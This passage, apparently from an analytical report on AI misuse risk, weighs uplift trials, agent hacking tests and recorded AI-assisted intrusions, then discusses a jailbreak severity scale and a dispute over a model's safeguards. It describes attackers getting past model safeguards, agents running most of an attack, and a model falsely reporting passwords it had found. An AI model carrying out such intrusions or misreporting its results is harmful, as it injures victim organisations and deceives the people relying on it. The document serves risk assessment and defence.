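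Nikolić and colleagues suggest a way to avoid stand-in questions. Developers could give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, along with harmful tasks whose results are easy to check, such as those in computer security. Researchers could then measure B and A on the same harmful tasks. OpenAI's comparison on CyberGym is close to this, but it covers one model and one attack. Repeating it on several generations of models, with both the jailbreaks ordinary people can find and the best available, would show whether the jailbreak tax is falling for attackers whose skill has not improved.

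## Can a person whose skill has not changed use the extra ability?

Even a jailbreak that leaves a model's ability intact helps an attacker only as far as she can use the answers. Her skill and the model may be complements, so that each is worth more when there is more of the other. A better model would then mainly help people who can ask it the right questions, notice its mistakes and carry out its instructions, and a novice would gain little. Alternatively, the model may substitute for skill by doing work that a novice would otherwise have to learn, and she would gain from each new generation.

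In the formula N × p × v, the disagreement is about v. Write v(s, m) for the harm that an attacker of skill s can do with a model of capability m. When she moves from an old model to a new one, she gains

v(s, m_new) − v(s, m_old)

Skill and model capability are complements if this gain grows with skill s, and substitutes if it shrinks. In either case, a person of fixed skill can do more damage with a more capable model if the gain is above zero at their skill level. Their damage stays flat only if they lack something the model can't supply at all, just as a better recipe doesn't help someone without an oven.

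Whether novices gain more than experts also depends on the measure. Suppose a new model raises a novice's chance of finishing a task from 1% to 4% and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance quadruples and the expert's grows by half, but the expert gains 20 percentage points and the novice only 3. If there are at least seven novices for every expert, the novices as a group gain more successes.

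### The weakest step

Suppose a task has five steps that must all go right, and a novice has a 50% chance at each. She finishes 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%. A model then raises her chance to 95% on four of the steps but can't help with the fifth. She now finishes 0.95⁴ × 0.5 of the time, or 41%. If her chance at the fifth step were 5% instead of 50%, the same help would have raised her success rate only from 0.3% to 4%.

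| Chance on each of the four steps the model helps with | Fifth step stuck at 50% | Fifth step stuck at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no model) | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 41% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 48% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 5.0% |

The model multiplies her chance by 13 in both columns, so a trial that reported only ratios would show the same result for both. But the step the model can't help with limits her chance, and that limit is ten times higher in one column than in the other.

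Most of the gain also comes early. Once the four steps are at 95%, all later improvements to the model can raise her chance of success by less than a quarter, from about 4% to at most 5%. Her chance could go higher only if a later model, or a machine under its control, could do the fifth step too. Raising that step from 5% to 95% would take her from 4% to 77%, a 19-fold gain. Damage by people of fixed skill could therefore level off for several generations of models and then jump.

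The example treats the steps as independent and allows one try at each. But an attacker who gets 20 tries at a step with a 5% chance of success will succeed at least once 64% of the time, so a step holds an attacker back only if it is both unlikely to succeed and hard to repeat.

### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

Most of the evidence on novices comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have access to an AI model with similar people who don't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that such trials increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing frontier models.

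UK AISI asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the gain in success rate depends on the internet group's rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with models would be 34%, and if half had succeeded, it would be 82%.

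Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could also do the work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups had the internet. One had AI tools blocked, and the other had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Each person worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

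The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group usually did somewhat better on single tasks. For instance, 68.8% of them kept a cell culture alive through several rounds of growth, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks in one statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

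That interval is consistent with anything from a modest loss to more than a doubling, because the trial had too few successes to narrow it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial suggests that AI didn't make novices several times better at typical tasks, an improvement many people might have expected from the models' exam scores, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

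Progress resembles the example of the weakest step. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. The exception was the last stage of molecular cloning, in which participants had to join pieces of DNA into a specified sequence. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for that stage, so although the AI group ordered its supplies sooner, its orders were no more accurate.

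This obstacle came partly from the models, and a later model might remove it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97% on the DNA cloning benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used, at maximum thinking and without a jailbreak. But participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into one continuous project, as a real attacker would.

Writing a protocol and carrying it out differ for several reasons. A novice can hand in a protocol that is mostly the model's work, but she has to handle the cells herself. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching somebody do a procedure conveys technique better than reading about it. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a likely point of failure is where AI, people and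 equipment have to work together.

Novices also struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one, or to know what to ask next. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Using the models more didn't predict success with the cell culture. But UK AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This may be because persistent people both ask more and succeed more, but the published summary gives no numbers to check this.

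### When the user is the bottleneck

Some of the loss occurs before laboratory work begins. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, multiplying their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, against 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts without it. The experts had at most half an hour for each question.

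But on many of the tests, the models did better alone than novices did with AI. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and a model alone scored 49%. On another set of laboratory questions, the scores were 42% and 61%. On average, these novices did not make full use of the models' ability. The main exception was a broad exam of very hard short-answer questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

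How much AI helped also depended on what novices already had. In a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the research paper on which the task was based. People without AI scored 58% and people with it 53%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers suspect that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search. An error in the task's instructions complicates the result, but plausibly much of a chatbot's value to a novice is in finding the right starting point.

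If novices get less out of a model because they use it badly, this loss could shrink for two reasons. People may get better at using AI, which would count as a gain in skill. Or newer models may be easier to use well, so someone whose skill has not changed would get more from them.

### Novices in hacking trials

A randomised trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND found that AI gave people little help with hacking (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three simulated end-to-end attacks, each with several stages. Half of the participants had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were statistically insignificant.

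On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds, which hints that it can substitute for skill. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. The researchers call this onboarding, meaning that the AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. It seems to have helped less in the later stages.

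Safeguards also slowed these people down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, 90% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder novices, though some participants may have had difficulty and not mentioned it in their written answers.

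*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied a narrower kind of help, code written by AI models. "Script kiddies" are low-skilled attackers who rely on tools that others have made. When 38 novices made 101 attempts at simulated tasks, code written by mid-2025 models took them 0.88 steps further (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The gain is measurable, but small if the task has many steps.

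In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden pieces of text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players who were given a chat assistant built on Claude models for a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Among players who reported little hacking expertise but a lot of experience with AI, 91% solved several challenges, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one. The groups were small and players rated their own expertise and experience, but the gap is wide.

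So the models could substitute for hacking knowledge if the user knew how to work with a model. Experienced AI users succeeded in 62% of their exchanges with the assistant, and inexperienced ones in 27%. Many of the weakest players pasted in a whole challenge, asked for the solution and, when that failed, asked again. Novice AI users made 91% of the errors in which the model's safeguards got in the way, and Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the players' frustration may have come from their own mistakes. One player with no hacking experience came second among the complete beginners by asking the assistant to explain things and using each explanation in the next task. But that player was also learning, so this isn't a case of fixed skill.

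Two reports on the same hacking competition disagree about which teams gained most from AI. Hack The Box, a security training company, ran the three-day event, in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the human-only teams, and that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell's (2026) *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reports that elite teams gained most, by up to 4.1 times, and that less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

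Both accounts may describe the same data through different measures, since solving more challenges and working faster are separate gains. Neither account shows how much a beginner benefits, because teams chose whether to bring an agent, and a team's final rank reflects its result as well as its starting skill. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one newcomer to hacking who used an AI agent for almost a year, and found that it made starting easier by giving her an overview and a structure. But she already had about six years of experience in computing, so she was a novice only at hacking.

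### Agents that need little skill

All of these people had to pass information between a model and a computer, or at least supervise the exchange. An agent does this itself. Tang and colleagues ran four agent programs, each with three Claude models, on the same 17 challenges that the players faced. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for about $95, and would have placed second among the human teams.

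Averaged over the four programs, agents solved 15% of the challenges with Claude Haiku 3.5, 35% with Opus 4.1 and 49% with Sonnet 4.5. No player was involved, so the whole gain came from the models. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of capability, because the researchers set lower spending limits for Haiku, but Sonnet beat Opus on a smaller budget. People still did better than the agents at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

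RAND then came closest to comparing model generations on tasks that people had attempted. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model run commands on a computer. The trial's participants had up to eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

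This result is strong evidence for substitution in tasks of this kind, but it has two limits. First, the models were newer and also worked as agents, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each change. Second, no novices took part. RAND's researchers started the agents, dealt with processes that had hung, and knew that each challenge had a solution. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people would find the tool daunting to install and run, although a chatbot can help with that too.

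Models have improved similarly at longer attacks. In its 2025 report, UK AISI found that models still struggled with simulated networks, in which an attacker has to succeed at many stages in a row. In one of its tests, a simulated attack with 32 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated networks.

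Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task, a small change at each step makes a large difference. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the reliability of each from 96.3% to 99% would raise the completion rate from 30% to 72%. No step here depends on the user's hands or knowledge, so a better model can improve all 32 at once, and no step that the model can't improve limits the completion rate.

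The simulations leave out things that might be such a step. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of this sort use passive systems, where nobody notices the intrusion and responds. An attacker also has to get past the model's safeguards, choose a target and profit from the break-in. Finding out whether people of limited skill manage this in practice requires looking at the record of real attacks.

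### Why software differs from biology

A model that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again within seconds, at almost no cost. A novice in a biology laboratory may wait days to learn that her cells have died, and a failed attempt uses up materials. An agent working on software can therefore often get past a step with a low chance of success by repeating it, while in biology such a step remains an obstacle.

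Success is also easier to recognise in software. A program either gives access or doesn't, so someone with no expertise can tell whether the model's advice was right. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had no such signal when a model recommended the wrong DNA fragment. Finished software is also easy to copy, whereas a successful experiment doesn't give the next person the lab skills needed to repeat it. RAND's researchers saw one agent build on a different model's earlier progress, which saved time and money.

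The contrast between software and biology is a matter of degree. Parts of biology, such as designing a DNA sequence, already happen on a computer, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that novices gain much more from AI there than at the bench. Hong and colleagues caution that their estimates may not hold for models with tools that automate laboratory work. If such tools spread, they could raise novices' success at the steps where chatbots have not. In software, novices could gain less from AI if defenders used it to fix known flaws faster, because the steps that remained would be harder for any model.

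### A trial across model generations

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which comparable novices attempt the same complete task with successive generations of models. Developers have come closest in biology. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran novice trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and again for Claude 4, and the notable uplift in planning to acquire a biological weapon helped persuade the company to put Opus 4 under stricter protections. But they also note that earlier uplift studies had extremely few participants, such as 8 to 10. Groups that small can reveal a very large effect but can hardly measure how it changes from one model to the next.

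*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that larger trials are possible. Researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. They compared only one pre-release model against internet access, so the trial doesn't show how the effect changes across model generations.

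The test proposed earlier, which gives successive generations of unguarded models to similar groups of novices, would also need a group with only internet access. All the groups must work at the same time, or later volunteers' greater experience with AI could look like an improvement in the models. The test should also include people with some expertise, to see whether the gain grows or shrinks with skill, and should try each model both as a chatbot and as an agent.

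The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on what share of them finish. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group. Four groups would require nearly 1,300 people and, at 156 hours each, about 200,000 hours in the laboratory. With eight hours each, as in RAND's trial, the same number of people would take about 10,000 hours. Counting the steps each person completes, as well as who finishes, would give more information from fewer people.

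Each model generation should also attempt the task alone, with one simple prompt and no human help. If the models alone kept improving while novices using them stayed level, skill would be the bottleneck, and better models would add little to the damage novices can do. If novices' results improved as fast as the models' own, the models would be replacing the novices' skill. An intermediate result is likely in biology. Researchers could then use the trial to find the steps where novices fall behind, and should retest those steps first when a new model or laboratory tool comes out.

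## What recorded attacks by people of limited skill show

RAND's agents broke into systems that nobody was defending, and the people who started them weren't novices. Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have described real intrusions in which AI carried out much of the attack. They often warn that AI makes unskilled attackers dangerous, but they seldom judge how skilled a particular attacker was.

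### Attackers whom investigators judged unskilled

The fullest judgement of this kind is in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic into a company's network. AWS rated the attackers' technical skill as low to medium. They used at least two commercial AI models, which AWS doesn't name. One wrote most of their tools and attack plans, and they consulted another when they got stuck inside a victim's network.

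The attackers scanned the internet for firewalls with exposed management pages and tried common passwords, so they didn't need a software flaw to break in. They then copied the complete password databases of several organisations and looked for backups, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware. But they couldn't adapt the AI's plans to networks that differed from what the plans assumed, or repair exploits that failed. When they met patched software or closed ports, they moved on to easier victims. In terms of N × p × v, AI increased the number of attempts far more than it increased the harm these attackers could do to a well-run network. AWS shared technical details with its partners but does not claim to have ended the campaign.

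In a case from June 2026, AI did more of the difficult work. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, researchers at OALABS studied a man who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and easily got past most of their safeguards. His instructions were often vague, and the agents filled in the rest by finding exposed services, writing and testing exploit code, and collecting passwords. it-daily's *AI agent–driven attack campaign* adds that he had taken over agents that software developers had set up for their own use. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) points out that he was still a beginner and left gaping holes in his own work.

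These two cases can't be compared by model capability because AWS did not say which models its attackers used. The targets also differed, so better models may not explain the difference between the cases.

The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August 2026. Two had built sophisticated software to steer AI models through an attack. The other two had less expertise but still broke into multiple targets, as NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports. The groups used versions of Claude and the open-weight DeepSeek models, almost always older ones. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers explains that the newest models are expensive and that ordinary customers also choose older ones to save money. Attackers may therefore be using models a generation or more behind the frontier, and a new model may not affect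 damage until its price falls.

In two cases, Anthropic judged the skill of people who did no hacking themselves. One, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), involved a UK seller of ransomware kits who seemed unable to write the encryption, or the code that hides the program from security software, without Claude. Anthropic banned the account. The seller's customers, whose skill is unknown, would do any damage, so this case shows only that an unskilled person can equip others.

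The other case concerns North Koreans who obtain remote engineering jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. Earlier workers had years of specialised training. The ones Anthropic found apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without Claude, yet they kept jobs at large companies. Most of their requests were for ordinary programming, so a safeguard that checks each request separately would have no grounds to block them. The scheme probably depends on the model's capability, because a worker whose assistant wrote bad code would soon lose the job. The FBI estimates that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of that comes from people who depend on AI.

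### Skilled attackers with the same tools

The same report describes a criminal, apparently not a novice, who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Claude broke into networks, used the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic argues that one person achieved what would once have taken a team. But it calls the operation sophisticated and never calls the criminal a beginner, and he gave Claude a file of his preferred methods.

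The operators of GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group, were not novices. In September 2025 they used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The operators had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the accounts over about ten days.

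Victim counts overstate how dangerous the FortiGate attackers were compared with the spies of GTG-1002, because the FortiGate attackers took whatever was open, whereas the spies had chosen their targets in advance. Expertise seems to have helped the spies mainly in building software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of accounts that Anthropic had banned, found that GTG-1002 used about as many attack techniques as dozens of accounts with medium risk scores, but stood out for how it combined them.

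That advantage may not last. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every class of attacker the company investigated was working in a similar way, and that anybody could download free software that provides much of the same automation. In one case, a French-speaking activist used Claude for a month on stolen access keys, attacked 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got inside at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and built a search engine to look up by name people linked to a political movement.

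So in the spring of 2026 an individual was doing something close to what a state group had done the previous autumn. This is the closest these cases come to evidence that damage grows at a given level of skill. The evidence is weak because Anthropic presents the activist as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced threats but does not rate this activist's ability. The activist had built a custom tool to find and test stolen keys, which suggests some programming skill. The free automation software also spread during the same months as the models improved, so either could explain the change.

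### What the cases can prove

The cases prove that people with little skill can break into real organisations with AI doing much of the work. They are much less informative about how often this happens or whether it is getting worse, largely because of how investigators learned of the attacks and what they know about the victims' losses. The table includes an October 2026 case from IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*, in which one hacker's agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies.

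| Attacker | How investigators found the attack | Known loss to victims |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate attackers, AWS | Attackers' own unprotected server | Stolen passwords and network details; no ransom reported |
| Intruder at 14 companies, it-daily and Fadilpašić | Session logs he left on a hacked server | Stolen data; no evidence of sale or extortion |
| Ransomware seller, Anthropic | Developer's investigation | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200; no count of victims |
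| Data extortionist, Anthropic | Developer's investigation | Demands of $75,000 to $500,000; no payments reported |
| Political activist, Anthropic | Developer's investigation | 12 to 26 GB of databases, including party donors and members |
| Website attacker, IBTimes UK | Publicly visible control software | Reuters could not tell whether data was taken |

In every case that outsiders uncovered, the attacker had left something in the open. The four groups CrowdStrike reported on had left their systems accessible on the web, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that the security company Gambit read a ransomware gang's chats with an AI agent because the gang had exposed its server. Outsiders' reports therefore miss careful attackers, and since carelessness is a sign of low skill, the reports probably exaggerate the share of AI-assisted attacks that novices commit. Developers can also catch attackers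 who protect their servers, but each developer sees only the use of its own models. When attackers split the work between different companies' models, as the FortiGate group did, no single developer sees the whole operation.

An attacker's skill is hard to judge from the outside. AWS had unusually good evidence because the attackers' notes recorded what they tried and failed to do when the AI couldn't help. Vague prompts are weaker evidence of low skill. The website attacker in the table gave his agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and nobody knows whether he lacked the skill to write more or had no need to. As agents improve, experts will write shorter instructions too, so prompts will become weaker evidence of skill.

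The known losses are a poor guide to harm. The extortionist's demands are weak evidence of what his victims paid, and the 600 firewalls can't be counted as 600 ruined companies. In influence operations, a lot of activity can cause little harm. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. The agency was professional, so the case isn't evidence about novices, but it shows that a limit other than the ability to produce material can keep v low.

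The number of attacks is changing as well. Anthropic argues that AI reduces the skill and labour an attack needs while leaving the possible payoff largely unchanged, which makes poorer targets worth attacking. Suppose a break-in used to cost a criminal $5,000 in labour, so that only victims likely to yield more than that were worth attacking. The website attacker paid about $50 in AI fees for each successful break-in, and at that cost almost any company would be worth attacking. Total damage could then rise steeply even if the damage from each attack stayed the same or fell.

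People who would never have attempted an attack without AI also count as attackers of unchanged skill, and the damage they cause has risen from zero. A growing number of them would support the view that damage grows with capability, but it wouldn't show that people who were already attacking with last year's model do more harm with this year's.

### Looking for a trend

Guru and colleagues come closest to measuring change over time. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to classify. They scored each account's risk out of 100, and the share with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The typical account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves, but more attackers in the second half wanted help inside networks they had already entered,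 whereas earlier they had asked mainly for malware. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards the riskiest activities without needing more skill.

The rise is large, but the score only partly measures damage. Up to 35 points depend on how much the model could help with the request and how the attacker accessed it, so a more capable model could raise scores without any increase in victims. Only 30 points concern impact, and those cover potential as well as actual harm.

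Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The odds that a banned account had at least medium risk rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. For detection alone to explain that, Anthropic would have to have become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is possible, since the company was investigating this kind of attack intensively, but it is a big improvement for six months.

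The claim about skill is less secure. Claude graded each attacker's sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, and this grade was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). Within the sample, skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variance in the other parts of the score. A low-skilled attacker can score highly, but average skill may still have changed from one half of the year to the next. Guru and colleagues saw more specialists in the second half, as well as more low- and mid-skilled people in live operations. They also don't separate the accounts by model version.

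Other data bear less directly on the question. *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that the security company Unit 42 analysed more than 750 serious incidents and found that AI had made attacks four times faster in a year. Unit 42 sells protection against AI-assisted attacks, and its figure doesn't distinguish novices from experts or one model from another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on news coverage. One entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), summarises a Google report on two years of attacks around the world. A count of such entries would track news coverage more closely than the number of attacks.

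Ransom payments and the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack are closer measures of real harm. But payments also depend on whether victims have backups and insurance, and professionals may be the first to exploit a new flaw. Like the other series described here, neither measure isolates the effect of a model generation. That would require records of which model the attackers used and how skilled they were, and victims rarely know either.

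### Attackers who wait or stay hidden

The record may understate the danger because capable attackers are waiting for stronger models, in which case the damage hasn't happened yet. Or such attackers may already be active but unnoticed, so that companies and police are recording the losses without connecting them to AI.

The record gives some support to the idea of hidden attackers. The groups CrowdStrike found were previously unreported, and it could study them only because they had left their systems open. The attackers who came to light show less sign of waiting for better models. They used cheap, older models immediately and repeatedly, as one would expect of people with no secret worth keeping. One experienced Russian-speaking criminal wanted a better model and didn't wait for it. Anthropic says he attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an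 unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach it failed, and he carried on with the access keys he had stolen.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period up to August 2026. It credits their safeguards, but older models may also have been good enough for the attackers and cheaper, and Fable 5 was available for only part of the period. Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had got past the safeguards unnoticed. The recorded cases are therefore evidence about misuse of models below the frontier, but they provide almost no evidence about what a novice could do with the strongest ones.

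### Data that would settle it

The most useful data are probably in developers' logs. Some attackers' accounts must have been active both before and after the release of a new model. A person's skill changes little in a few weeks, so a developer could compare what the same attackers achieved with the old model and the new one. It could use attackers who stayed on the old model over the same weeks to estimate how much of any change came from practice, better automation software or easier targets. The developer would need to record how many targets each attacker tried, how well defended they were and how far the attacker got. It would also need to record any change in safeguards at the release, since new safeguards might stop the weakest attackers and leave only the better ones to compare.

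Independent researchers could help estimate how many attackers developers miss. Suppose developers have banned 400 attackers, and researchers using their own methods find 10, of whom developers had already banned 2. This would suggest that developers catch about one attacker in five, so the total would be about 2,000. A sample of ten is too small for a precise estimate, and the true total would be higher if careless attackers are the easiest for both groups to find.

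AI developers can't tell from their logs how much a theft cost the victim. Insurers and police often know that, but not which model the attacker used. If they and the developers matched their records of the same attacks, they could compare losses from attackers of similar skill across model generations and exclude breaches that no attacker directed, such as the one at Hugging Face. If losses per attacker rose with each generation while the attackers' skill and the safeguards stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that damage grows with capability. If losses rose only because there were more attackers, the main effect of better models would be to draw more people into attacking, and defenders would gain more from protecting easy targets than from preparing for stronger attacks on hard ones.

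## How much of what a jailbreak unlocks is new to the attacker?

The FortiGate attackers relied on common passwords, which criminals were trying long before they had AI models, so it is unclear how much of the damage they could have done without AI. Anthropic drafted a scale for jailbreaks to answer that kind of question, and published it in July 2026, days after the end of a dispute with the US government about how much one jailbreak mattered.

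### A scale that starts from existing tools

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from level 0 (informational) to level 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic is developing it with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive security work. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

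- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, such as scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
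- Ease of weaponization: how little effort, and how little skill with language models, it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. The assessor may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes one of Anthropic's examples from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is level 4, while a harmless SQL injection example (a common attack on databases) from ordinary tutorials is level 0.

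In the earlier Log4Shell example, the same output rates as severe in 2021 and as level 0 today. In 2021 an assessor would have had grounds to raise the level further, because the flaw was new and in widely used software. Today an attacker could still use the model to break into an organisation that never installed the fix, but the scoring stops at the first axis because the attacker could have done the same with a scanner.

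Adding the scores undervalues secret jailbreaks. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a technique that took a criminal months to develop might score 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability. Its total would be 11, and publishing it would raise the total to 15. Counting discoverability helps a developer who is sorting reports from honest researchers and wants to know how soon others will find the same technique. It is less useful for rating a jailbreak that a criminal is saving for a better model, because he already has it.

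The scale also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. A jailbreak that lets a beginner do what any competent intruder can do would score low on capability gain, even though this may be the main way that people of limited skill come to do more damage. Mitchell's account is a little more generous, since he reports that a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money an attack needs. In the notation used earlier, what a jailbreak adds for an attacker of skill s is

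v(s, jailbroken model) − v(s, best alternative)

The best alternative to a jailbroken model also depends on the attacker. An expert can run a scanner and interpret the results, but a beginner may not know that scanners exist.

While the dispute was still going on, the Washington think tank CNAS recommended in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the US government judge a jailbreak by its universality, its depth, what it unlocks and how widely it could spread. Depth, the main difference from Anthropic's scale, records whether the technique works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. That would be useful, because jailbroken models can lose much more ability on long tasks than on exam questions. CNAS also assigns low severity to abilities that are already available, but it has no rule that ends the assessment there.

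### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it.

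Two days later, Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a Politico report that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

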